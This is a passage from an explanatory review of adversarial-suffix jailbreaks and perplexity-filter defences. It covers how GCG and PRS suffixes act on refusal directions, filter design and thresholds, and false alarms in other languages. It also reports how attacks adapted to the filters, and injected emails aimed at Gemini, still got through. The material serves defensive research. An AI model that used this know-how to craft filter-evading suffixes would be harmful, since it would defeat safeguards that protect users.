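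The similarity results are the most direct evidence on meaning. If suffixes relied on words about their original topic, they should work much better on questions about similar topics. They did work slightly better, but similarity explained less than 5% of the variation in every model. Similarity here was measured from the models' own activations, which may reflect more than topic. With an independent measure of sentence similarity, the share never exceeded 0.6%.

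This test is still indirect because Ball and colleagues compared questions with one another rather than suffixes with outputs. They also left out the question each suffix was made for, where related words would be most useful. All the questions were harmful, so a suffix could contain words that relate to harmful requests in general and help with many of them.

Push also explains less than its large coefficients suggest. The researchers measured it just before the answer begins, along a direction already known to control refusal, so we would expect suffixes with a large push to prevent refusals. Push and attention dominance both describe what a successful suffix does to the model's internal state, but not which tokens do it or why. A word could produce either effect through its meaning, its position or some quirk of training.

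### Is there any meaning in a suffix?

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) looked for meaning in the activations, using pairs of generated stories to find directions for 1,036 concepts, such as honesty and its opposite, deception. They measured how GCG suffixes changed the activations of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B at the last token before the answer. The suffixes moved the activations towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher.

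The cipher result is intriguing because a garbled suffix looks a little like a cipher, but these shifts describe the model's state after it has read both the request and the suffix. A model about to comply with a harmful request may well be in a state associated with harmful content, whatever the suffix contains. Scherbakov and colleagues also chose their concepts for relevance to safety, so they were likely to find changes of that kind. They caution that a strong reading for one concept may come from a related one.

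The shifts seem to contribute to the attacks. When the researchers pushed the activations in the opposite direction, the average harmfulness score of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.53 to 0.08 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.34 to 0.20 for Llama-3.1-8B. Random pushes of the same size lowered the Qwen score to 0.38 and hardly changed the Llama score. A defender could therefore use the direction of the shift without interpreting the suffix.

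Other studies disagree about whether the tokens carry meaning. *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) argues that jailbreaking suffixes may contain meaningful features. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) describes the optimised tokens in its attacks on three open models as unrelated in meaning to the harmful query. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) studied suffixes that changed the answers of Jev, a model that returns decisions instead of text. It found that these suffixes depended on particular words, sometimes including words in the developer's question, and stopped working when shuffled.

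These findings are compatible if "meaning" covers more than topic. A suffix may need certain words in a certain order because they resemble a question, a document format or an instruction, even if none of them refers to the subject of the request. A method that looks for words related to the output would miss such a suffix.

A more direct study would run Rakotonirina and colleagues' replacement test on suffixes that work. It would also compare each suffix's words with the topic of its request, using suffixes made for other requests as a baseline. Without that baseline, a few related words could easily be coincidence.

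### Which models the evidence covers

The studies of attention, refusal and concepts cover small open models from the DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Vicuna families. The largest is Vicuna-13B and the newest is Qwen3-8B, from 2025. None of the studies tests the current Claude, GPT or Gemini models, whose activations outside researchers cannot inspect. The studies also concern unreadable suffixes, but some attacks use fluent text.

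Even among these small models, the three quantities that Ball and colleagues measured explain 69% of the variation in success for Qwen-2.5-3B but only 19% for Llama-3.2-1B. Unlike the models in the attention and refusal studies, many current models reason at length before they answer. In such models, a suffix that acts mainly on the last few tokens before the output would affect the start of the reasoning and might have less influence on the answer.

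## How do perplexity filters work, and what do they catch?

A perplexity filter checks a prompt before the protected model answers it. The filter measures how well a language model predicts the text and flags the prompt if the prediction is too poor. GCG puts no limit on the NLL of the prompt, so the suffixes it finds are usually very improbable as text. A defender can use this without knowing how a suffix works inside the model. The procedure has five steps:

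1. Choose a language model to do the scoring.
2. Compute the NLL of each token in the prompt.
3. Average these values over the whole prompt, or over short stretches called windows, and in that case keep the highest average.
4. Compare the result with a threshold chosen in advance from ordinary text.
5. Reject a prompt that exceeds the threshold, or send it on for further checks.

### The scoring model

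The protected model can compute the perplexity of the prompts it receives. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, call this a self-perplexity filter. It takes little computation, because a model can produce next-token probabilities while it reads the prompt. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, which describes Google DeepMind's tests, think a well-implemented filter might need no extra computation.

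A perplexity filter can score prompts with a separate model, which can be much smaller than the protected one and works even when the protected model's probabilities are unavailable. Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) reports that defenders more often use a separate model, to score all prompts on one scale, while attackers who measure perplexity typically use the target model.

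The choice of model affects which texts look unusual. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a study of how to recognise machine-written text, notes that GPT-2 was trained mostly on English and gives weaker, less stable probabilities for other languages. A filter that uses GPT-2 may therefore give an ordinary question in another language a high score.

A threshold chosen for one scoring model also can't be reused with another. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different models are not comparable. One reason is that models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same text a total NLL of 60. If one splits it into 10 tokens, the mean NLL per token is 6 and the perplexity is about 400. If the other splits it into 12, the mean is 5 and the perplexity is about 150.

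### Whole prompts and windows

The simplest filter averages the NLL of all the tokens in the prompt, which works well if the prompt is short. Suppose each token of a normal request has an NLL of 4.1 and each token of a suffix has an NLL of 11.7. These illustrative values are close to the averages Cherepanova and Zou reported for natural and optimised prompts.

| Text scored | Mean NLL | Perplexity |
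|---|---|---|
| 30 natural tokens | 4.10 | 60 |
| 30 natural tokens and a 20-token suffix | 7.14 | 1,260 |
| 480 natural tokens and the same suffix | 4.40 | 82 |
| A 10-token window inside the suffix | 11.70 | 120,000 |

The suffix raises the perplexity of the short prompt about twentyfold. In the long prompt it makes up only 4% of the tokens, so perplexity rises from 60 to 82, which is well within the range of ordinary writing. A threshold of 1,000 would stop the first attack and miss the second, although both use the same suffix.

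Windows solve this problem because the surrounding text no longer enters the average. For a window of $w$ tokens, the score of a prompt is

$$S_w=\max_j\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=j}^{j+w-1}\ell_i\Big),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the NLL of token $i$ and $j$ is the position where the window starts. The window can slide along one token at a time, or the filter can cut the prompt into consecutive chunks, as Jain and colleagues did. A 20-token suffix always fills at least one 10-token chunk completely, wherever it begins, so in the example its score is about 120,000 in both the short and the long prompt.

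Window length is a compromise. In a very short window, one rare name or typing error can produce a high average. A long window again mixes the suffix with normal text. For example, a 40-token window that holds the whole suffix and 20 natural tokens scores only about 2,700. Jain and colleagues found that ten tokens worked best on average across attacks of several lengths, while Shi and colleagues got the best results with 20.

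Judging a prompt by its highest-scoring window makes false alarms more likely for long prompts, which have more chances to contain an odd passage. If each window of normal text had a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt with 50 windows would have about a 5% chance of being flagged. The threshold therefore has to be set using windowed scores, preferably from prompts of realistic length.

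A defender can also reduce dilution by scoring only the part of the prompt that an attacker could have written. Shi and colleagues studied attacks hidden in emails that Google's Gemini reads for a user. Their filter scored only the retrieved email, not the user's request or the earlier conversation. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* evaluates each token separately, using its perplexity and its neighbouring tokens.

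### The threshold

The usual method is to decide what share of harmless prompts the filter may flag and derive the threshold from that. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write it as

$$\tau_\alpha=Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x):x\in C\}\big).$$

Here $C$ is a set of harmless prompts, $s(x)$ is the score of prompt $x$, $\alpha$ is the permitted false positive rate, and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the value that a share $\alpha$ of the scores exceeds. With 200 harmless prompts and a permitted rate of 5%, only about ten scores lie above the threshold, so the true false positive rate could reach about 9% by chance, even if users' prompts were of the same kind as those in $C$. In practice users' prompts often differ from those in $C$, which can raise the rate further.

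This method needs no examples of attacks. Alon and Kamfonas instead used labelled attacks to find the threshold that best balanced missed attacks against false alarms, which was a perplexity of 997. That value suits their mix of prompts, their attack and GPT-2, and is not a general boundary between normal and adversarial text.

Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity score among AdvBench's harmful requests, without suffixes. The requests are in ordinary English, so they could serve as a sample of normal language. Because none of them scores above the threshold, the filter lets them all through.

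### Rejecting or escalating

Jain and colleagues consider rejecting flagged prompts outright too disruptive, because even a modest false positive rate would block many legitimate requests. They suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences or using the flags to identify malicious users.

One such defence is to have another model paraphrase the prompt, which usually keeps the request but loses the exact suffix tokens that the attack depends on. When Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase every prompt, the success rate of GCG attacks fell from 79% to 5% for Vicuna and from 96% to 33% for Guanaco, another open chat model. Both rates were close to those for harmful requests with no suffix. However, answers to ordinary instructions became about 10% to 15% worse by an automatic comparison. If the system paraphrased only the prompts that the filter flagged, most users would avoid that loss.

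### Perplexity and prompt length

Alon and Kamfonas tested whether perplexity could distinguish GCG attacks from a wide range of ordinary prompts. They used GCG on Vicuna-7B to generate 20 suffixes for each of 67 harmful requests. With the starting strings included, they had 1,407 attack prompts. They counted failed attempts as attacks too, because a defender also wants to know about those.

Nearly 90% of the attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000 under GPT-2. After the researchers excluded prompts that still had the starting suffix, all the remaining prompts scored above 200. For comparison, they collected about 175,000 harmless prompts, including chat messages, reading-comprehension questions and requests about code. Most had much lower perplexities, but some scored ten times as high as the attacks.

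Many of these harmless outliers were very short. A model has little context for predicting the first few tokens of a text, and in a short message those tokens make up most of the average. Single-word messages, such as "continue" or "thanks", had no score because GPT-2 had no preceding text to predict them from. Such messages make sense as replies in a conversation but are hard to predict on their own.

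The attacks, by contrast, each contained a complete request and a suffix, so they had high perplexity and moderate length. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both quantities using LightGBM, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Such a classifier can flag a 50-token prompt with a perplexity of 2,000 without flagging a three-token prompt with the same perplexity.

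They judged the results by the F2 score. If $P$ is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks (precision) and $R$ the share of attacks that the filter flags (recall), then

$$F_2=\frac{5PR}{4P+R}.$$

Unlike F1, this score gives recall more weight than precision, so missed attacks count for more than false alarms.

| Method | F2, all attacks | F2, without human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
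| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier with perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set. This count and the F2 scores together imply at most one false positive among roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts. Taking length into account thus removed almost all the false positives that a simple threshold would have produced.

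This result depends on the test data being similar to the training data. The harmless prompts in both sets came from the same seven collections, and the attacks all came from the same 67 requests, so suffixes for the same request probably appeared in both. The classifier also learned the typical length of a short request with a suffix. If the same suffix followed a long document, the prompt would be longer and, because of dilution, have a lower perplexity. Windows address that case directly, unlike adding length as a second feature.

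The classifier caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. They were readable and had normal perplexities, so neither feature distinguished them from other prompts.

### Near-total detection of ordinary GCG attacks

Jain and colleagues tested both the whole-prompt filter and the windowed one on five open chat models with six or seven billion parameters. They ran GCG for 500 steps on Vicuna and Guanaco together to produce 20-token suffixes, then used the attacks on all five models. The table shows how often the attacks worked without a filter and how often they got past each one:

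| Model | Attack success without a filter | Passed whole-prompt filter | Passed windowed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| Falcon-7B | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| MPT-7B | 12% | 0% | 0% |

The attacks rarely succeeded against ChatGLM and MPT even without filters, so the results for the other three models matter most. On those three, the filters stopped attacks that would usually have succeeded.

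The whole-prompt filter did as well as the windowed one because AdvBench requests are short. A 20-token suffix makes up a large part of such a prompt, as in the second row of the dilution example, so the test could reveal little of the windowed filter's advantage. The threshold was also set using the same kind of request that the attacks contained. A service that receives long documents, code and several languages would have to raise the threshold or accept more false alarms.

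The search that produced these attacks did not account for the filter. Jain and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, which do account for it, and some of those got through.

### Later tests

Other researchers have confirmed that the filters stop ordinary GCG attacks. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) used Llama-2-7B to calculate perplexity for all the models they tested. With this filter, GCG attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time on each of four models. However, PAIR, an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request in readable English, still succeeded 69% of the time on Vicuna.

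Shi and colleagues found somewhat lower detection rates on emails. They used an attack that searches for a suffix of random-looking tokens, and set the filter's threshold using harmless emails. The filter detected 75% of the attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash with no false positives, and 68% of those on Gemini 1.5 Pro at a false positive rate of 1%. It detected 90% of the attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro when the suffixes had been developed on Gemma 2, a smaller Google model. Harmless emails may contain web addresses or code, which are also hard to predict, so a threshold that lets these emails through will let some attacks through too.

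Perplexity filters catch some kinds of jailbreak much more reliably than others. In November 2026, Tehabsim and colleagues tested a windowed filter on twelve families of published jailbreaks on four open models, with a threshold set to flag 5% of real users' harmless prompts. One family, SAA, combines a fixed template with an optimised suffix. The filter caught every SAA prompt on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, but only 25% on Vicuna. Averaged over all twelve families, it caught between 12% and 25% of prompts, depending on the model.

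Only two of the twelve families, SAA and a version of GCG, rely on optimised suffixes. A filter that caught every attack in those two and nothing else would average 17% across all twelve, which is close to the observed results. Tehabsim and colleagues don't give separate perplexity results for the GCG family, but they report that the filter worked less well on fluent attacks.

They also compared the perplexity filter with four detectors that examine a model's activations or gradients. On Llama-3, three of these caught between 65% and 74% of attacks on average, about three times as many as the perplexity filter. Yet all four caught fewer than 1% of the SAA prompts, while the perplexity filter caught all of them. A perplexity filter can therefore be a useful supplement to other detectors, even if it would be a poor defence by itself.

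### What the score responds to

A perplexity filter detects the improbable text that an unconstrained search produces. Hu and colleagues found that probability is a poor guide to ordinary grammatical errors, but a GCG suffix is much easier to recognise because nearly every token in it is improbable.

An ungrammatical string can still have low perplexity if it is repetitive. Alon and Kamfonas found that prompts ending in 20 exclamation marks, GCG's usual starting suffix, had perplexities below 18, lower than much ordinary English. The perplexity is low because a model can easily predict the remaining marks after the first few. In their tests this starting suffix did not jailbreak the model, so letting these prompts through a filter would have been harmless.

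The filter doesn't detect harmful intent either. Without a suffix, all the AdvBench requests passed Jain and colleagues' filter. Conversely, a filter can flag optimised strings that ask for nothing harmful. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) examined secret prompts that developers use to prove that a model is theirs, including 128 produced by a GCG-based method. Perplexity under Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, separated those 128 almost perfectly from real users' questions.

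An example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) shows how little perplexity depends on meaning. Under GPT-2, "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237, and the misspelled "This film is goodd" 1,045. The typo leaves the meaning intact but raises the perplexity nearly eightfold, enough to exceed a threshold of 1,000, while reversing the meaning does not even double it.

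A perplexity filter scores the prompt before there is any output, so it doesn't check whether the two are connected. Related words within an optimised prompt could make one another slightly more probable, but the effect seems to be small, since Llama 2 predicted Cherepanova and Zou's prompts about as poorly as random tokens. Loose relatedness in meaning therefore does little to help an optimised prompt pass the filter, and a lack of it doesn't cause the filter to flag the prompt.

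For the same reason, the filter misses attacks written in fluent text. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested a perplexity detector on 100 readable jailbreaks, most of them from public sources, across six models and five thresholds. The detector flagged none of them in the resulting 3,000 records. These records repeat the same 100 prompts, so they are weaker evidence than 3,000 separate attacks would be. Lowering the threshold would not have helped much, because the jailbreaks had perplexities at or below the normal range, and a threshold low enough to catch them would also have flagged most harmless prompts.

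## Which attacks get past perplexity filters, and which harmless prompts do they stop?

Perplexity filters stop nearly all GCG attacks that aren't designed to evade them, but attacks designed to pass the filters can keep most of their strength. Readable attacks often pass even when they aren't designed to. The filters also stop a good deal of harmless text, especially code and some languages other than English, and lowering the threshold to catch more attacks blocks more harmless text too.

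### The 2023 belief

In 2023, adapting an attack to a perplexity filter seemed to ruin the attack. Jain and colleagues had changed the objective of GCG so that it also rewarded natural-looking text:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{target}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{ppl}}$$

Here $L_{\text{target}}$ is the usual loss, which is low if the model is likely to comply, and $L_{\text{ppl}}$ is low if the prompt has low perplexity. With $\alpha=0$ this is ordinary GCG, and with $\alpha=1$ the search minimises only $L_{\text{ppl}}$. They tried several values of $\alpha$ on 100 AdvBench requests.

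As the weight on perplexity rose, the success rate quickly fell below that of harmful requests with no suffix. At a weight of 0.1, the attacks worked about as often as requests without one. Nearly all of these attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Shorter suffixes did better, and at the best length 52% of attacks worked and 32% passed the windowed filter. If the two outcomes were unrelated, about one attack in six would have both worked and passed that filter.

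Jain and colleagues concluded that the search could not satisfy both demands. In attacks on image classifiers, they noted, a search usually meets a combined objective easily. But they blamed the search methods of the time rather than a property of language, and warned that better methods might appear.

### A filter built from word pairs

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, reached a different conclusion with stronger attacks and a very simple filter. The filter contains no neural network. It relies on a table of how often each token follows each other token in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and program code. The probability of a token depends only on the one before it:

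$$P(w_i\mid w_{i-1})=\frac{C(w_{i-1},w_i)}{C(w_{i-1})}$$

$C$ is the number of times a token or pair occurs in the collection. If "daily" occurred a million times and "daily life" 20,000 times, "life" would have a probability of 0.02 after "daily". The researchers added one to every pair's count, so a pair that never occurs has a very small probability instead of zero.

The filter computes perplexity over every stretch of eight tokens and flags a prompt if any stretch scores above 38,276. The researchers chose this threshold so that 99.9% of ten million stretches of natural text would pass. The same share of about 27,600 ordinary instructions from another collection also passed. Counting longer sequences, of up to six tokens, separated attacks from natural text less well, because many longer sequences in normal text are missing from the counts.

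The threshold is lenient. The filter uses the Llama 2 vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000 on any text. The filter passes some stretches of text that its table predicts worse than that model would. The threshold has to be this lenient because a model that uses only the previous token often assigns low probability to normal writing.

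### How adapted attacks performed

The researchers tested five attacks on ten open chat models, using 300 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. GCG and PRS, a random search, both produce unreadable suffixes. PRS also places the request inside a fixed template, much like the SAA attacks in Tehabsim and colleagues' tests. The other three attacks (AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST) aim for fluent text from the start. The table shows average success rates:

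| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack not adapted | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The 1% for GCG is the average of the ten models' rates. The paper prints 0.09, which is their sum.

The filter stopped almost all unadapted PRS and GCG attacks, as in earlier tests, but had much less effect on the three fluent ones. It did little against adapted attacks of either kind. The success rate of PRS fell by no more than five percentage points on seven of the ten models, and the largest drop was from 82% to 63%, on Llama-2-7B. The two unreadable attacks, PRS and GCG, still succeeded more often on average than the three fluent ones, so the filter did not force attackers to use a weaker method.

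The PRS figures don't show how much the suffix contributes, since the template may account for much of the attack's success. GCG has no template, so it is better evidence about suffixes alone, and its success rate fell by only about a seventh. The language model that graded the answers in this study agreed with human graders 92% of the time but missed 18% of harmful answers. The true success rates may therefore be somewhat higher, but the same model graded every column of the table, so comparisons between columns are fairly reliable.

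### Why the two studies disagree

The filter's simplicity does not explain the difference. The researchers also adapted PRS to a windowed filter like the one Jain and colleagues had used, with Llama-2-7B computing the perplexity of the prompts it received. The attack succeeded on 62% of 50 requests, the same rate as against the word-pair filter, compared with 90% without a filter. All the resulting prompts also passed a filter that scored the whole prompt.

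The objective probably explains part of the difference. The 2023 objective kept rewarding lower perplexity even when this weakened the attack, whereas the adapted attacks of 2025 only had to keep perplexity below the filter's threshold. Better search methods also played a role, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the adapted version of GCG still worked in the later study.

The thresholds also differed. The 2025 filters let through 99.9% of natural text, while the windowed filter of 2023 stopped almost one in eleven harmless instructions. A stricter filter holds up better. When the researchers lowered the word-pair threshold so that only 95% of natural text passed, PRS had difficulty exceeding a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. But that 95% refers to stretches of eight tokens, so the filter could stop considerably more than 5% of whole harmless prompts.

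The researchers adapted prompts to various thresholds on Llama-2-7B, then tried them on six larger models, including GPT-4o. For most of these models, the success rate stayed high even with prompts made for the stricter thresholds. The newest models in that test date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about those in use today.

A filter that an attacker can get past may still increase the computation an attack needs. For Llama-2-7B, the adapted attack needed about 1.5 times as much computation with the word-pair filter as with no filter, and about seven times as much when the model scored its own prompts. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model* argues that this increase gives a false sense of security, because the attacks succeed equally often in the end. Jain and colleagues had argued, by contrast, that a defence has value if it dramatically increases the computation an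 attacker needs. A sevenfold increase is small by that standard, since they estimate that GCG already needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier.

### What the word pairs show

The filter is only a table of counts, so the researchers could look up every pair of neighbouring tokens in a successful attack. They ranked all pairs by frequency and compared attacks with ordinary instructions. On Llama-2-7B, the original PRS attack relied heavily on pairs that never occur in the trillion tokens. The adapted version seldom used such pairs, and its mix of common and rare pairs was much closer to that of ordinary instructions.

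Most published suffixes are therefore extremely improbable because of how the search works, not because the attack requires it. There are about a billion possible pairs of tokens, and ordinary writing uses a small fraction of them. A search that ignores frequency will mostly find rare pairs, and nothing makes it replace them if they work. Nando Tezoh and colleagues found something similar with harmless questions, where a search that favoured ordinary text could avoid rare tokens with little loss of performance.

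The adapted suffixes are still not readable, however. The paper prints one that contains everyday pairs such as "daily life" but forms no sensible sentences. These are the median perplexities of PRS suffixes for Llama-2-7B:

| Scored by | Original attack | Attack adapted to the word-pair filter |
|---|---|---|
| Word-pair table | 12,056,473 | 36,045 |
| Llama-2-7B | 784,487 | 56,338 |

The adapted suffixes have perplexities just under the threshold of 38,276 when measured with the word-pair table. Their perplexities remain far above the researchers' threshold of 5,000 when measured with Llama-2-7B, which takes all the preceding text into account. A neural filter would therefore catch most suffixes adapted only to word pairs, but not those adapted to the neural filter itself, which succeeded 62% of the time.

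On Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, even the original attack used fairly common pairs. The researchers suggest that the model's developers may have included gibberish attacks in its safety training, which would have made it harder to attack with very unnatural text. The filter still stopped every unadapted PRS attack on the model, because a few rare pairs close together are enough to exceed the threshold. Adapting the attack reduced its success rate only from 97% to 96%.

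The researchers also identified the kinds of text the pairs come from. For most models, adapted attacks drew heavily on pairs found in program code, but adapted GCG attacks on Llama-2-7B instead had an unusually large share of pairs from Reddit. This makes the filter hard to tighten, because a threshold low enough to exclude these pairs would also exclude some programmers' questions and informal messages.

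### Readable attacks on Gemini

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter against three attacks that tried to make Gemini reveal a user's passport number. Beam Search used an unreadable suffix in emails, while in Actor-Critic and TAP a language model wrote and revised the hidden instructions in plain English. At a false positive rate of 1%, the filter detected 69% of the Beam Search attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro and none of the Actor-Critic or TAP attacks.

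A later test on Gemini 2.0 measured something else. From the instructions that each method produced, the researchers picked the one that succeeded most often with the filter in place. They hid these instructions in a calendar event this time, and again allowed the filter a false positive rate of 1%:

| Attack | No defence | Filter, attack not adapted | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search (unreadable) | 99% | 98% | 68% |
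| TAP (readable) | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Actor-Critic (readable) | 97% | 65% | 75% |

The 98% for Beam Search and the good detection rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro measure different things, so they don't conflict. A filter may catch 69% of unreadable attacks, but an attacker who can test several needs only one to get through. If each attack had an independent 31% chance of passing, at least one of ten attempts would pass about 98% of the time. A detection rate averaged over many attacks can therefore make a filter look much safer than it is against someone who can try repeatedly.

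Two of the three methods did worse after adaptation. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended model guided the search poorly, so attacks developed without the filter were stronger. A defender who tested only the adapted Beam Search attacks would have measured a 68% success rate and missed that the unadapted attacks reached 98%, so the relevant figure is the highest success rate from either kind of test. The drop to 65% for Actor-Critic is harder to interpret, since the filter had detected none of these attacks on the earlier model.

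Another defence in the same study did much better without examining the suspicious text. A separate model received only the user's request and Gemini's proposed action, and checked whether the action made sense. For example, sending an email would not fit a request for a summary. None of the three adapted attacks succeeded more than 3% of the time against this check. The check works only if the attacker's goal differs clearly from the user's, but it doesn't depend on whether the attack is readable.

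Suffixes can be fluent too. *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) reports that a published perplexity filter reduced the success rate of its fluent suffixes only from 76.9% to 76.0%, while the rate for GCG suffixes fell from 64.7% to 1.0%. Repetition also lowers perplexity. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that malicious documents with repeated text could have lower perplexity than the clean documents around them.

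### Harmless prompts that look improbable

To find out how many harmless prompts their filters would stop, Jain and colleagues ran them on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions for chatbots. On average, 93.7% of the instructions passed the whole-prompt filter and 91.1% passed the windowed one. The share that each filter flagged depended on which model computed the perplexity:

| Scoring model | Flagged by whole-prompt filter | Flagged by windowed filter |
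|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Jain and colleagues set the thresholds with AdvBench requests, which are short, tidy English sentences. Real instructions vary more, and some have higher perplexity than any AdvBench request. Thresholds based on a broader sample would flag fewer harmless prompts, but they would also be easier for adapted attacks to pass.

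Some harmless text is hard to predict. Shi and colleagues name code, web addresses and mathematics as likely causes of false alarms, and doubt that one threshold and window length can suit every topic. A web address may contain an arbitrary string of letters and digits that no model could predict. Code contains names the programmer made up, and a formula may use any symbol for any quantity. Windowed filters are especially sensitive to such passages because one long address can fill a whole window, even if the rest of the message is plain English.

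Typing errors have a similar effect. Jain and colleagues note that perplexity rises immediately when a text contains grammar mistakes or doesn't follow logically from what came before. They did not measure how many misspelled prompts their filters stop, but in the "goodd" example, one extra letter raised the perplexity of a short sentence nearly eightfold. People who type quickly or are still learning the language are therefore more likely to trigger the filter.

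The clearest figures on false alarms concern languages. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model* had the 300 HarmBench requests translated into twelve languages and ran the word-pair filter on them. The requests are harmful, but they contain no attack suffix, and the filter responds only to word pairs. They can therefore stand in for ordinary sentences in each language:

| Language | Rejected |
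|---|---|
| Finnish | 68.7% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% |
| Polish | 52.3% |
| Czech | 51.7% |
| French | 37.7% |
| German | 29.0% |
| Spanish | 26.3% |
| Turkish | 17.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% |
| Japanese | 0.3% |
| English (original) | 0.3% |
| Korean, Chinese | 0.0% |

The paper describes the rates as relatively low for most of the languages with simpler word forms. That seems to understate them, since the filter rejected between a quarter and two fifths of the requests in French, German and Spanish, which are in this group. A threshold that almost never affects English speakers would make a service nearly unusable in Finnish.

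The filter's word counts come from a collection that is officially English only, so it contains few normal Finnish or Hungarian token pairs. These languages also build long words from many parts, which the tokenizer cuts into fragments that seldom occur together in English text. The low rates for Russian, Japanese, Korean and Chinese are more surprising, but the tokenizer may explain them too. It splits text in these scripts into very small pieces, often single characters or parts of characters, and pairs of these pieces may be common even in a mostly English collection. A filter based on a multilingual model would probably give different rates, but the defender would have to measure them for each language.

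An overall false positive rate can hide these differences. Suppose that 5% of a service's prompts are in Finnish and the rest are in English. At the rates in the table, the filter would reject only about 3.7% of all prompts, but more than nine in ten of those would be in Finnish. A separate threshold for each language would be fairer, but with a higher threshold for Finnish, the filter would also let through attacks it would otherwise stop.

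### Why most alarms are false

When attacks are rare, even a modest false positive rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, of which 10 are attacks, and its filter catches all 10. If the filter also flags 8.9% of the 9,990 harmless prompts, as the windowed filter did on AlpacaEval, it produces about 890 false alarms, and only about 1% of all its alarms are real.

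In general, if $\pi$ is the share of prompts that are attacks, $R$ the share of attacks that the filter catches and $F$ its false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}.$$

When attacks are rare, $F$ affects this result far more than $R$ does. If the filter caught only half of the attacks, the share of real alarms would fall from about 1.1% to 0.6%, but a lower false positive rate could raise it many times over. The table keeps the 10 attacks in 10,000 prompts and assumes that the filter catches all of them:

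| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 8.9% | 889 | 1% |
| 1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 50% |

The number of attacks is invented, and a real service may receive fewer. If 1 in 10,000 prompts were an attack, even a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean about ten false alarms for each attack.

At the 1% false-alarm rate that Shi and colleagues allowed, a human reviewer would still look at ten harmless prompts for every attack. At 0.1%, reviewing every alarm becomes practical. But the researchers designed the word-pair filter for a 0.1% rate, and the adapted PRS attacks still succeeded against it 82% of the time. We could then no longer assume that the filter catches every attack, and most of the remaining alarms would again be false.

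## Can a detector that looks at coherence do better?

A detector that tracks a model's predictions along the prompt can catch fluent suffixes more often than a windowed perplexity filter does. But the gain is modest, and the developers of the best-documented example did not test it against attacks designed to evade it. The classifiers that AI companies described in 2026 instead use the model's internal activations to detect harmful content, whether or not the text is coherent.

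"Coherence" can refer to at least four signals, which a defender would measure in different ways:

- Continuity: whether the model's predictions behave in the same way from the start of the prompt to the end.
- Topical match: whether the parts of the prompt concern the same subject.
- Stability under rewording: whether the model still gives the same kind of answer after small changes to the prompt.
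- Internal activations: whether the prompt puts the model in a different internal state from ordinary text.

These signals can conflict. A user who asks for a summary and then pastes in a contract changes topic and style halfway through, but the request still works when reworded. A suffix may stay on the same topic as the request but fail after one small change.

### Adding up entropy along the prompt

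A windowed filter judges each window separately, so a suffix that is slightly unusual throughout may never push a single window over the threshold. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) instead adds up small deviations across tokens. Its detector, CPD Online, looks for a change point, a position after which the values stay higher than before.

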